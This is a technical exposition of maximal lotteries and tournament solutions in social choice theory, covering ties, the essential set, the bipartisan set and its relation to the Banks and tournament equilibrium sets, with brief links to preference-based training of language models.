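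*Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig 2015) reports simulations of the bipartisan set, which depends only on which option wins each comparison. Each average came from 100 runs with 51 voters. In one model, every ranking was equally likely. In another, voters and options were points in a plane, and voters preferred the options closest to them. With at least ten options, the bipartisan set left out at least 75% of them on average in every reasonable version of the models in which voters had consistent rankings.

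In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl and colleagues also simulated lotteries that take the size of each majority into account. They drew 100,000 electorates for each combination of number of voters and number of options, with every possible division of the voters among the rankings equally likely. The table compares their results for 501 voters with the probabilities from Brandl's theorem.

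| Options available | Margins from | Support of 1 | Support of 3 | Support of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | simulated voters | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | random game | 31.3% | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| 11 | simulated voters | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.8% |
| 11 | random game | 1.1% | 16.1% | 82.8% |
| 21 | simulated voters | 30.9% | 47.8% | 21.3% |
| 21 | random game | 0.002% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With 21 options, the average support size was 2.87 for the simulated voters, compared with 10.5 in a random game. When the simulation ignored the sizes of the majorities, the average was 3.18.

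The difference arises because voters who rank the options violate the symmetry assumption. If a single voter prefers *a* to *b* to *c*, reversing both margins of *b* makes *b* beat *a*, *c* beat *b* and *a* beat *c*, a cycle that no ranking can produce. With more voters, cycles are possible but still rarer than symmetry would require. Even if every ranking is equally likely, a Condorcet winner exists with probability at least 63% with seven options, according to a result by Fishburn that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite. In a random game the probability is 11%.

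Maximal lotteries probably randomize even less for real electorates than for simulated ones, because models of this kind tend to underestimate how often a Condorcet winner exists. When Seedig examined PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, it contained 354 sets of majority comparisons without ties, and 345 of them had a Condorcet winner. In each of the other nine, including one with 242 options, at most four options could reach every other option in one or two steps, where each step goes from an option to one it beats. The bipartisan set contains only such options and always has an odd number of them, so it had at most three in each of the nine.

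## How ties produce many maximal lotteries

There can be more than one maximal lottery only if some even-sized set of options has a Pfaffian of 0. For two options, the Pfaffian is the margin, so the simplest cause is a tied pair. Exact duplicates always tie with each other, and their joint probability can be split between them in any way. With four or more options, the margins can also balance so that there are infinitely many maximal lotteries even when no pair is tied.

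### A tied pair at the top

If there are only two options and they tie, every lottery over them is maximal. Brandl and colleagues point out that no deterministic rule can choose between the two without violating basic fairness conditions.

Other options can limit the mixture. In the five-voter election with the fifth voter indifferent between *c* and *a*, a mixture of *a* and *c* must give *a* a probability of at least 3/4, because *b* loses to *a* by 1 and beats *c* by 3.

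If an option never loses but ties with at least one other, choosing it with certainty is a maximal lottery, but never the only one, because it leaves out the tied option, which earns 0 against it. If a maximal lottery mixes exactly two options, there are infinitely many maximal lotteries, because the support of a unique maximal lottery has odd size.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery is unique even when other options tie with each other. It can also be unique when there are ties between options to which it gives positive probability. Suppose five options form a ring in which each beats the next by 1, and the other five pairs tie. The equal lottery is maximal and gives every option positive probability, so every maximal lottery must have an expected margin of exactly 0 against each option. The two neighbours of each option therefore have equal probabilities. Moving around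 the ring two steps at a time reaches all five options, so all the probabilities are equal and the maximal lottery is unique.

In a ring of four, moving two steps at a time reaches only the opposite option. Opposite options must have equal probabilities, but any split of the total probability between the two pairs works. The maximal lotteries range from (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2).

### Duplicates

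Two options are exact duplicates if they have the same margin against every option. Moving probability from one to the other doesn't change any opponent's payoff, so only their total probability matters. If we add an exact duplicate of *a* to the original five-voter election, *a* and its duplicate can split a probability of 3/5 in any proportion, while *b* and *c* still get 1/5 each.

Brandl and colleagues prove a more general result for variants that are not exact duplicates. They call a set of options a component if every voter ranks its members next to each other, so that all of them have the same margins against the options outside. We can find the maximal lotteries in two steps:

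1. Replace the component with a single option and find a maximal lottery.
2. Divide that option's probability according to a maximal lottery of the component on its own.

The method works because the expected margin between two lotteries is the sum of two parts, one from the election with the single option and one from comparisons within the component. If both steps use maximal lotteries, neither part can be negative.

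The component's total probability therefore doesn't depend on how many variants it contains, but the division within it can be very sensitive to the votes. If each of the five voters has a strict preference between *a* and its variant *a*′, one of the two must win by at least three votes to two, and the winner gets the whole 3/5. The 3/5 can be split between them in any way only if they tie.

Language models often produce near-duplicate responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model often puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, so a sample of responses may contain the same answer in several wordings. Developers can merge exact copies more easily than responses that differ slightly.

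Reward learning handles duplicates differently. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn candidate. Adding copies of a response changes these averages. In the original five-voter election, *b* has the highest Borda score. With four tied copies of *b*, *a* has the highest score, because *a* beats *b* and is now compared with it more often. The maximal lotteries give the copies of *b* a total probability of 1/5, however many there are.

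### A balance with no tied pair

The following four options have no ties and no duplicates:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| *b* | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| *d* | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

Every option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Pfaffian is 1 · 3 − 1 · 1 + (−2) · 1 = 0.

If every voter has a strict ranking, the margins are either all odd or all even, so these margins can't occur. But an even number of voters can produce margins twice as large, which have the same maximal lotteries. Adding two voters can make x beat y by 2 without affecting any other margin. The first ranks x first, y second and the others below them. The second ranks the others first, in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Nine such pairs, or 18 voters, give the doubled margins. Brandl and colleagues prove that voters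 with strict rankings can produce any skew-symmetric matrix of rational numbers in this way, up to a scaling factor.

A lottery is maximal if it meets four conditions:

- against *a*: 2p(*d*) − p(*b*) − p(*c*) ≥ 0
- against *b*: p(*a*) − p(*c*) − p(*d*) ≥ 0
- against *c*: p(*a*) + p(*b*) − 3p(*d*) ≥ 0
- against *d*: p(*b*) + 3p(*c*) − 2p(*a*) ≥ 0

The lottery (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) makes all four expressions equal to 0, so it is maximal. Because it gives every option positive probability, complementary slackness implies that every other maximal lottery also makes them equal to 0. We can therefore replace the inequalities with equations.

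Let t be the probability of *d*. The first equation gives p(*b*) + p(*c*) = 2t, and the second gives p(*a*) = p(*c*) + t. The probabilities sum to 1, so p(*c*) + 4t = 1. This determines the other three probabilities, and the remaining two equations then hold automatically. The solutions are

(1 − 3t, 6t − 1, 1 − 4t, t).

The probability of *b* is nonnegative only if t ≥ 1/6, and that of *c* only if t ≤ 1/4. So the maximal lotteries form a line segment from (1/2, 0, 1/3, 1/6) to (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4).

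Without *b*, the other three options form a cycle: *a* beats *c* by 1, *c* beats *d* by 3, and *d* beats *a* by 2. Giving each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two produces the first endpoint. Against this lottery, *b* earns −1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 0. Without *c*, the options *a*, *b* and *d* also form a cycle, which gives the second endpoint, and *c* earns −1/4 − 1/2 + 3/4 = 0 against it. So *b* and *c* each tie with a *mixture* of the other three options, even though no two options tie.

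### What happens when one margin changes

Suppose that *a*'s margin over *b* changes from 1 to 1 + ε. The Pfaffian becomes 3ε, so it is no longer 0.

| ε | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|
| positive | (1/2, 0, 1/3, 1/6) only |
| 0 | the whole segment |
| between −1 and 0 | (1, 2, 0, 1 + ε)/(4 + ε) only |

If ε is positive, *b* earns −ε/2 against the first endpoint. This lottery doesn't use *b*, so the change doesn't affect how it does against the other options, and it is now the only maximal lottery. If ε is slightly negative, *b* earns a positive amount against the first endpoint, which is therefore no longer maximal. The cycle of *a*, *b* and *d* now gives the unique maximal lottery, and *c* loses to it. As ε approaches 0 from below, this lottery approaches the second endpoint. The probability of *b* is therefore about 1/2 when ε is just below 0 and 0 when ε is positive.

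With the 18 voters, one more ballot can have an even larger effect. If the new voter ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the unique maximal lottery is (7/13, 0, 3/13, 3/13), so *b* is never chosen. If the new voter has the reverse ranking, the unique maximal lottery is (1/7, 5/7, 0, 1/7), so *b* is chosen more than 70% of the time.

Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, proved that if two games have sufficiently similar payoffs, every equilibrium strategy of the second is close to some equilibrium strategy of the first. This property, called upper hemicontinuity, limits where a small change in the payoffs can move the lottery. For maximal lotteries it follows from the definition. Suppose that the matrices M₁, M₂, … approach M, and that their maximal lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p. Every entry of each pₖᵀMₖ is at least 0, so every entry of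 the limit pᵀM is too, and p is maximal for M.

The reverse does not hold, because a lottery can be maximal for M even if slightly different matrices have no maximal lottery close to it. The midpoint of the segment is maximal when ε = 0, but for any other small ε the only maximal lottery is at or near one of the endpoints. Moving away from a balance can therefore eliminate most of the maximal lotteries at once, but it cannot create new ones far from the old ones.

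The same property implies that if two responses have almost the same margins against every option, their total probability must be close to a total that exact duplicates could receive. In the five-voter election with two nearly identical versions of *a*, this total is close to 3/5. A small change in the votes can still completely change how this total is divided between the two versions.

Upper hemicontinuity doesn't determine which of the old lotteries the new one will be close to. *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation* lists the stability of non-unique optimal strategies as a topic for further research.

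### The shape of the set

The set of maximal lotteries is always a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a segment, a triangle or a pyramid. A single point also counts. Its dimension depends on E, the set of options that at least one maximal lottery uses, and on the margin matrix M_E restricted to those options. The solutions of M_E p = 0, which include every maximal lottery, form the kernel of M_E, and the dimension of the polytope is

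dim ker(M_E) − 1 = |E| − rank(M_E) − 1.

Raghavan's proof in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* starts with a maximal lottery p that uses every option in E. By averaging, we can choose p so that every option outside E also strictly loses to it. As in the proof that the support of a unique equilibrium has odd size, moving p slightly in the direction of any solution of M_E v = 0 and rescaling still gives a maximal lottery. We subtract 1 because the probabilities must sum to 1.

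In the four-option example, E contains all four options and the matrix has rank 2, so the dimension is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, as expected for a segment. When two exactly opposed electorates vote together, the matrix has rank 0, so the dimension is one less than the number of options.

Each exact duplicate of an option in E adds one dimension to the set of maximal lotteries, because it increases |E| by 1 without changing the rank. In the original five-voter election, the set is a segment with two copies of *a* and a triangle with three.

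The rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even. So if E has an even number of options, the dimension is odd and there are infinitely many maximal lotteries. If E has an odd number, the dimension is even. It can be 0, which makes the maximal lottery unique, but it can also be larger. With three copies of *a*, for example, E has five options and the dimension is 2.

The polytope can have two types of face, which Shapley and colleagues call "natural" and "unnatural". On a natural face, an option in E has probability 0. On an unnatural face, an option outside E stops losing to the lottery. Both ends of the four-option segment are natural, since *b* has probability 0 at one and *c* has probability 0 at the other. When *a* and *c* tie in the five-voter election, the segment has one end of each type. At the natural end, *c* has probability 0 and *a* has probability 1. At the unnatural end, *a*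 has probability 3/4 and *b* stops losing to the lottery.

Sometimes the polytope contains lotteries that no small change in the votes can select. Brandl and colleagues prove that every corner is the limit of unique maximal lotteries from nearby electorates. Their construction also works for any other maximal lottery whose support has odd size. For example, suppose three options all tie and we want to select (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). We can add a weak cycle in which the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, with margins in the ratio 1:3:2. That lottery is then the only maximal one, however small the margins are.

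In the four-option example, by contrast, if a small change produces a unique maximal lottery, that lottery must be close to an endpoint. Every lottery between the endpoints gives positive probability to all four options, and so does every lottery close enough to it. Such a lottery can't be the only maximal lottery, because a unique maximal lottery has an odd number of options in its support.

### The essential set

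Different maximal lotteries may have different supports. In the four-option example, one endpoint uses *a*, *c* and *d*, the other uses *a*, *b* and *d*, and the lotteries between them use all four options. Dutta and Laslier (1999), in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, use the essential set E, the union of all the supports, to avoid having to choose one.

The essential set is well defined even when the maximal lottery is not unique, because it depends only on the margins. It is the support of some maximal lottery, and it consists of exactly the options that earn 0 against *every* maximal lottery.

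Dutta and Laslier prove that the essential set does not change when an option outside it is removed, or when the margins between options outside it change. They also prove that an option in the essential set stays there if its margin over another option increases.

Removing an option outside the essential set doesn't change that set, but it can change which lotteries are maximal. When *a* and *c* tie in the five-voter election, the essential set contains just these two options, and a maximal lottery must choose *a* with probability at least 3/4. If we remove *b*, every mixture of *a* and *c* is maximal.

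The essential set depends on the size of each majority, not only on which option wins. Dutta and Laslier show this with six options, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, and a number α that affects the margins. The essential set consists of the three *a*s if α is less than 2, the three *b*s if α is greater than 2, and all six options if α equals 2.

The following margins have this property. Let the *a*s form a cycle with margins of 1, and let the *b*s form another. Each *b* beats the *a* with the same number by α and loses to the other two *a*s by 1. The equal lottery over the *a*s then earns (1 + 1 − α)/3 against each *b*, which is positive when α is below 2, zero at 2 and negative above 2. As α passes 2, the essential set changes from the *a*s to the *b*s, although no majority changes direction. At α = 2 there are infinitely many maximal lotteries, and again no pair is tied.

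The essential set can also include weakly dominated options. When *a* and *c* tie in the five-voter election, *a* weakly dominates *c*, meaning that *a* does at least as well as *c* against every option and better against *b*. But *c* is still in the essential set because a maximal lottery can give it a probability of up to 1/4.

Dutta and Laslier considered removing weakly dominated options repeatedly and then finding the essential set of what is left. This always leaves at least one option, and in the five-voter example it leaves only *a*. But the procedure can drop an option because that option has improved, which is a serious flaw. In one of their examples, it selects *a*₁ and *b*₁ when *a*₁ ties with *a*₃, but only *b*₁ when *a*₁ beats *a*₃ and nothing else changes. They conclude that choosing some weakly dominated options is a drawback that comes with allowing ties.

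### What the lotteries share and where they differ

When the options are a language model's responses, each equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival and exactly half the time against every other equilibrium policy. In zero-sum games generally, equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, and all equilibria give the same expected payoff (Brandt, Brill and Suksompong, 2014, *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem*).

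The two players in an equilibrium may therefore use different strategies even if the game is symmetric. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if two policies form an equilibrium, each also forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself. So if training produces an equilibrium with two different policies, it has found two solutions to the same problem, and either can be used on its own.

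Every option in the essential set has an expected margin of 0 against every maximal lottery, so the lotteries' results can differ only against opponents that sometimes use an option outside the set. The four-option example has no options outside the set, so every opponent has an expected margin of 0 against every maximal lottery, and overall win rates can't distinguish the segment's two endpoints.

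The options people see can still be very different. Option *b* never appears at one endpoint but appears half the time at the other. However we coordinate the random draws from the two endpoints, they produce different options at least 7 times out of 12 on average.

Lotteries with the same expected margin can also differ in how often they win and lose. Suppose the opponent always plays *a*. The first endpoint loses the majority vote with probability 1/3 and wins it with probability 1/6. The second loses with probability 1/2 and wins with probability 1/4. Both lose by 1 and win by 2, so each has an expected margin of 0. Whether the expected margin is the right measure depends on how often the lottery is used. Brandt and colleagues quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued that if a game is played only once, it isn't clear why a player should care about the expected payoff.

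Some maximal lotteries do better than others against options outside the essential set. When *a* and *c* tie in the five-voter election, choosing *a* with certainty wins 60% of the votes against *b*, while choosing *a* with probability 3/4 and *c* with probability 1/4 wins only 50% against *b*. Both lotteries are maximal, because the definition requires only that a lottery never loses on average.

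## The bipartisan set and its place among tournament solutions

If the sizes of majority wins are ignored, an election reduces to its tournament, the record of which option wins each pair. In the tournament game, a player's payoff is 1 for picking an option that beats the opponent's, −1 for picking one that loses to it, and 0 if both pick the same option. The payoffs between different options are odd integers, so the game has exactly one equilibrium strategy. In 1993 Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proposed the support of this strategy as a way to choose from a tournament and called it the bipartisan set.

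The name, which Brandl and colleagues credit to the economist Roger Myerson, comes from electoral competition. Two parties each choose a platform, and the party whose platform a majority prefers wins. Unless there is a Condorcet winner, a party that always proposes the same platform will lose to a rival that anticipates it. The bipartisan set contains the platforms the parties would randomize over if they cared only about winning. If they cared about the margin of victory, they would play the game with the full margin matrix, which De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon call the plurality game in *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (2000).

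A small election shows how the two games differ. Two voters rank four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. The other three voters have the rankings *bcda*, *dacb* and *dcab*. Option *a* beats *b* by four votes to one, and every other pair splits three to two:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| *b* | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| *d* | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

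In the tournament game, the 3 becomes a 1. Options *a*, *b* and *d* then form a balanced cycle, so the lottery that gives each of them 1/3 earns 0 against each of the three. Since *a* and *b* beat *c* and *d* loses to it, the lottery earns an average of 1/3 against *c*. It is therefore the equilibrium strategy, and the bipartisan set is {*a*, *b*, *d*}.

The equilibrium probabilities can differ between options, but a higher probability doesn't mean a stronger option. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in *Tournament Solutions* that if we kept only the options with the highest probability, an option could drop out because it won an additional comparison.

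We can think of the probabilities as group sizes. They can be written as whole-number weights that are all odd, and we replace each option in the bipartisan set with a group whose size is the option's weight. An odd-sized group can always be arranged so that each member beats half of the others. Every option in the enlarged set then wins exactly as many comparisons as it loses, while every option outside the set loses more of its comparisons with the set than it wins. Thananopavarn's variant of rock, paper, scissors had weights 1:1:1:3:3. If we replace each of the two heavy moves with a cycle of three, we get nine moves, each of which beats four and loses to four. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) uses a construction of this kind to relate the bipartisan set to the Copeland set, the set of options with the most wins.

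### From the top cycle to the bipartisan set

A tournament solution is a rule that selects one or more options from every tournament. Three of the best-known solutions always contain the bipartisan set. We can tell them apart by adding a fifth option, *e*, to the four, where *e* beats *b* and loses to the other three.

The *top cycle* is the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it. Here it contains all five options. Option *e* wins only one comparison but still belongs, because *e* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *d*, and *d* beats *a*.

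The *uncovered set* is smaller and contains the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. In the example, *e* beats only *b*, and *a* beats both *e* and *b*, so *a* covers *e*. The other four options are uncovered. For example, *b* doesn't cover *c*, because *c* beats *e* and *b* doesn't.

But the only reason to keep *c* is its win over *e*, which we have already rejected. Without *e*, *b* does cover *c*. The *minimal covering set* deals with this problem. It is the smallest set in which no member covers another when we compare only members, and some member covers any outside option when we add that option alone to the set. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that every tournament has exactly one such set. In the example it is {*a*, *b*, *d*}, which is also the bipartisan set.

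In every tournament,

bipartisan set ⊆ minimal covering set ⊆ uncovered set ⊆ top cycle.

The last inclusion holds because an option outside the top cycle loses to everything inside, so it can beat only other outside options. Every member of the top cycle beats those too, so it covers the outside option. The middle inclusion follows from removing all covered options, then repeating this among the remaining options until none is covered. The resulting set satisfies both conditions for a covering set, so it contains the smallest covering set.

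A covered option has probability 0 in the equilibrium of the tournament game. Suppose that *b* covers *c*. Then *b* beats *c* and every option that *c* beats, so *b* earns at least as much as *c* against every option, and against *c* itself *b* earns 1 while *c* earns 0. If the equilibrium strategy gave *c* positive probability, then *c* would earn exactly 0 against it, by complementary slackness, and *b* would earn more than 0. This is impossible, because no option can earn more than 0 against an equilibrium strategy.

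A similar argument shows that the bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set. Let q be the equilibrium strategy when both players may use only the minimal covering set. For any outside option y, some member x covers y on that set, so against q, y earns no more than x, which earns at most 0. So q is also an equilibrium strategy of the whole game. Since the whole game has only one equilibrium strategy, the bipartisan set is the support of q, which lies inside the minimal covering set.

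The bipartisan set can be strictly smaller than the other three solutions. Place options 1 to 5 around a circle and let each beat the next two. Add a sixth option that beats 1 and 3 and loses to 2, 4 and 5. The equal lottery over the first five beats the sixth by 1/5 on average, so the bipartisan set excludes the sixth. But no other option beats both 1 and 3, so nothing covers the sixth, and the other three solutions keep all six options. An option is uncovered if no rival that beats it also beats everything it beats, even if it loses on average to a lottery over its rivals.

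### The Banks set and the tournament equilibrium set

Two other well-known solutions do not fit into this chain. The *Banks set* is defined using rankings of some of the options in which each option beats all those below it. An option belongs to the Banks set if it is at the top of such a ranking and no option beats everything in the ranking. These are the options that can win when a committee repeatedly votes between the current winner and the next proposal, and its members vote strategically.

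Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton asked in 1995 whether the Banks set and the bipartisan set always have an option in common. *Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions* reports the first tournament in which neither set contains the other, found by exhaustive computer search. In *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, Brandt and Grundbacher (2023) showed that the two sets can have no option in common, using a tournament of 36 options in which every option belongs to exactly one of them.

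The tournament's bipartisan set consists of the nine moves in the game described above, which form a cycle of three groups, each itself a cycle of three. A subset without a cycle can draw on at most two of the groups and take at most two options from each, so it has at most four options. There are 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 such subsets of four. Each of the other 27 options in the tournament corresponds to one of these subsets, beating the four options in it and losing to the other five of the nine.

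The equal lottery over the nine therefore beats each of the 27 by 1/9, which makes the nine the bipartisan set. But if one of the nine is at the top of a ranking of four, some option outside the ranking always beats all four. This was hardest to ensure for rankings that include some of the 27. With the nine excluded, the Banks set contains all of the 27, because it is never empty and the 27 are interchangeable. The bipartisan set does better here by number of wins, since each of its options beats 19 others, while each option in the Banks set beats 17.

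The smallest tournament in which the bipartisan set and the Banks set are disjoint has between 11 and 36 options. But the Banks set always shares an option with the minimal covering set.

The *tournament equilibrium set*, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990, selects options according to the quality of the options that beat them. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) describes the definition in terms of serious challengers. An option's serious challengers are those selected when the same rule is applied to all the options that beat it. A set is retentive if it contains the serious challengers of each of its members. The tournament equilibrium set is the union of all retentive sets that have no smaller retentive set inside them. The definition is recursive, but the process ends because each step applies the rule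 to a smaller tournament.

For example, in a cycle where *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each option has one serious challenger, the one that beats it. A retentive set that contains *a* must contain *c*, and therefore *b*, so the rule selects all three.

The tournament equilibrium set always lies inside the Banks set, so it shares no options with the bipartisan set in the tournament with 36 options.

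### How many options survive in a random tournament

If a fair coin toss decides every comparison, the bipartisan set contains half of the options on average, as David Fisher and Richard Reeves found in 1995. Brandl's formula for random games gives the same average. For tournaments, this is because reversing all the comparisons of an option x always moves x into or out of the bipartisan set. If x loses on average to the equilibrium strategy of the other options, that strategy remains the equilibrium and leaves x out. If x beats it on average, the new equilibrium strategy has to use x. A tie is impossible because the strategy has an odd number of odd weights. So x belongs to the bipartisan set in exactly half of all tournaments.

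The uncovered set is far less selective. For y to cover x, y must beat x, which has probability 1/2. For each of the other n − 2 options, it must also not happen that x beats the option while y loses to it. This has probability 3/4 for each option, so y covers x with probability

(1/2) · (3/4)ⁿ⁻².

With 50 options there are 2,450 ordered pairs, and the expected number in which the first option covers the second is about 0.0012. So in more than 99.8% of tournaments no option covers another, and the uncovered set and the top cycle both contain all 50 options. The bipartisan set contains 25 options on average.

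*Tournament Solutions* cites results that even the minimal covering set and the Banks set almost always contain every option when the tournament is large. Experiments suggest that the tournament equilibrium set does too, so its intricate definition gains little in this setting. Elections, however, usually have a Condorcet winner, and then all of these solutions select that option alone.

### Why no smaller set behaves as consistently

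Half of the options may still be too many. We could shorten the list further by keeping only the members of the bipartisan set that beat the most options, but removing an option that this rule does not select can change which options it selects. In the four-option election, *a* and *b* each win two comparisons and *d* wins one, so the rule selects *a* and *b*. If *d* becomes unavailable, *b* has fewer wins than *a*, and the rule selects only *a*.

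A rule satisfies *inheritance* if removing unselected options leaves every selected option in place. The uncovered set also violates inheritance, because it loses *c* when *e* is removed, even though it never contained *e*. The bipartisan set satisfies inheritance because an equilibrium strategy remains an equilibrium strategy when options it doesn't use are removed.

*Stability* is a stronger condition. Besides inheritance, it requires that removing unselected options adds no new ones to the selection, and that if a rule selects the same set from two lists, it also selects that set from the two lists combined. The bipartisan set is stable because whether an outside option loses to the equilibrium strategy does not depend on which other outside options are available. The top cycle and the minimal covering set are also stable.

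Whether the tournament equilibrium set is stable was an open question for more than twenty years. Mathematicians first proved that counterexamples with about 10¹³⁶ options exist, without constructing one. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) gives an explicit tournament of 24 options in which stability fails.

They also prove that no stable tournament solution is more discriminating than the bipartisan set. In particular, no stable solution always selects from within the bipartisan set while sometimes selecting fewer options. Their proof relies on a connection between stability and the symmetry used above, in which reversing all of an option's comparisons moves it into or out of the bipartisan set.

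In July 2026 Brandl and Brandt showed that inheritance alone rules out such a refinement. They derive this from their theorem about rules for games, and the same parity argument works here. Suppose a rule F satisfies inheritance and selects only options in the bipartisan set, and let X be the set F selects from some list. If we remove everything outside X, F still selects all of X, so X is its own bipartisan set and has odd size. If we put back one option, the bipartisan set still contains X, and it can't contain the extra option because its size would then be even. So the extra option doesn't beat the equilibrium strategy on X. The same is true of every option outside X, so X is the bipartisan set of the whole list.

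F is therefore the bipartisan set. Any rule that narrows this set further will, in some tournament, stop selecting an option when only unselected options have been removed. Someone who needs a single winner may still accept such a rule.

Stability also gives voters some protection against manipulation. According to a theorem cited in *Tournament Solutions*, if a rule is stable and never drops a selected option because it wins more comparisons, no voter can obtain a set they clearly prefer by misreporting their preferences. A voter clearly prefers the new set if every option in it is at least as good for them as every option in the old one, and the reverse is not true. The guarantee is weak, since most pairs of sets can't be compared this way. But the Copeland set violates it, and so does every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner and sometimes selects a single option when there is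 none.

### Computing the sets

The linear program that finds a maximal lottery also finds the bipartisan set, in time polynomial in the number of options. The top cycle and the uncovered set are also easy to compute.

The minimal covering set is harder to find, but we can start with the bipartisan set, B. We look for options x outside B that no member of B covers within B ∪ {x}. If there are any, we add the bipartisan set of those options to B and repeat. When none are left, B is the minimal covering set. In the example with five options on a circle, we start with those five, find that none of them covers the sixth, and add it.

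Deciding whether the Banks set contains a particular option is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. But it is easy to find *some* option in the set by going through the options in any order and keeping each one that beats all those kept so far. The last one kept belongs to the Banks set.

In November 2026 Dickey and Terzoglou proved that the corresponding problem for the tournament equilibrium set is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and they include deciding whether a logical formula such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z …" is true. Researchers had known since 2008 that the tournament equilibrium set problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE, but they had not known its exact complexity.

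The proof converts such a formula into a tournament. Some options represent the variables, and removing or keeping them represents the values 0 and 1. For each quantifier, the tournament includes two options that lose to different versions of the same smaller tournament, one for each value. To find their serious challengers, we have to apply the rule to both versions, so the rule is nested in the same way as the quantifiers.

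Deciding whether a *given* option belongs to the tournament equilibrium set is hard even when there is only one minimal retentive set. The tournaments in the proof have a unique minimal retentive set, even when restricted to any subset of the options. Finding one member of the tournament equilibrium set in these tournaments takes only quadratic time.

### What changes when the size of a victory counts

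In the four-option election, the bipartisan set is {*a*, *b*, *d*}. The maximal lottery, which uses the actual margins, gives probability 1/3 to each of *a*, *c* and *d*. These three also form a cycle in which every margin is 1, so the lottery's expected margin against each of them is 0. Its expected margin against *b* is 1/3, because *a* beats *b* by 3 while *c* and *d* each lose to *b* by 1. The maximal lottery is unique because all the margins are odd.

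Neither support contains the other, since one uses *b* and the other uses *c*. Since *b* covers *c*, a maximal lottery can use a covered option and leave out the option that covers it. The proof that covered options have probability 0 doesn't apply here, because it relies on *b* doing at least as well as *c* against every third option. When the size of a defeat counts, *b* does worse than *c* against *a*, losing by 3 while *c* loses by only 1.

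De Donder and colleagues define a form of covering that takes this into account. One option covers a second in the weighted sense if it beats the second and its margin against every other option is at least as large as the second's. The proof works again with this definition, so a maximal lottery never gives positive probability to an option covered in this sense. In the example, *b* no longer covers *c*.

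They do the same for the other solutions by treating each as a game-theoretic concept that applies to either game. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option weakly dominates. The minimal covering set is the smallest set such that, for each outside option, some member weakly dominates it against opponents who choose only from the set. The top cycle is the smallest set such that, against opponents restricted in the same way, each outside option does strictly worse than some mixture of the set's members.

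| Solution | Effect of using the margins |
|---|---|
| Top cycle | stays the same or shrinks |
| Uncovered set | stays the same or grows |
| Minimal covering set | stays the same or grows |
| Bipartisan set | can change to a set with no options in common |

Weighted covering uses more information than ordinary covering but is harder to achieve, so it eliminates fewer options. If *a* beats three others by 1 each, and those three form a cycle with margins of 5, then *a* is a Condorcet winner but doesn't cover any of them in the weighted sense. The weighted uncovered set therefore contains all four options, although the only maximal lottery selects *a* with certainty.

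The inclusions also no longer form a chain. When all margins are odd, the support of the maximal lottery lies inside both the weighted minimal covering set and the weighted top cycle, but neither of these two sets always contains the other. When margins can be even, including 0, the essential set takes the place of the support.

The six-option example from Dutta and Laslier shows that the two supports can be disjoint. The maximal lottery selects only *b*s once their victories are large enough, while the bipartisan set always contains only the *a*s. De Donder and colleagues use a version with larger margins, in which the bipartisan set is also the uncovered set. Every option that the maximal lottery can select is therefore covered, in the ordinary sense, by some other option.

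Such cases seem to be very rare. Brandl and colleagues simulated millions of elections and found only a handful with disjoint supports. The two supports almost always coincided, largely because there was usually a Condorcet winner.

### Payoffs between the two games

The tournament game and the plurality game belong to a larger family, which Fishburn described in 1984. Each game in the family uses a function τ to convert margins into payoffs. This function never decreases as the margin grows, gives opposite payoffs for opposite margins, and satisfies τ(1) = 1. The tournament game counts every win as 1, and the plurality game sets τ(k) = k. Other choices of τ fall between these two or give large majorities even more influence than the plurality game does.

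In the four-option election, only τ(3) matters, because every other margin is 1.

| τ(3) | Probabilities of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
|---|---|
| 1 (tournament game) | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 |
| √3 (square root of the margin) | 0.27, 0.27, 0, 0.46 |
| 2 | any mixture of (1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2) and (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 3 (plurality game) | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 9 (square of the margin) | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 |

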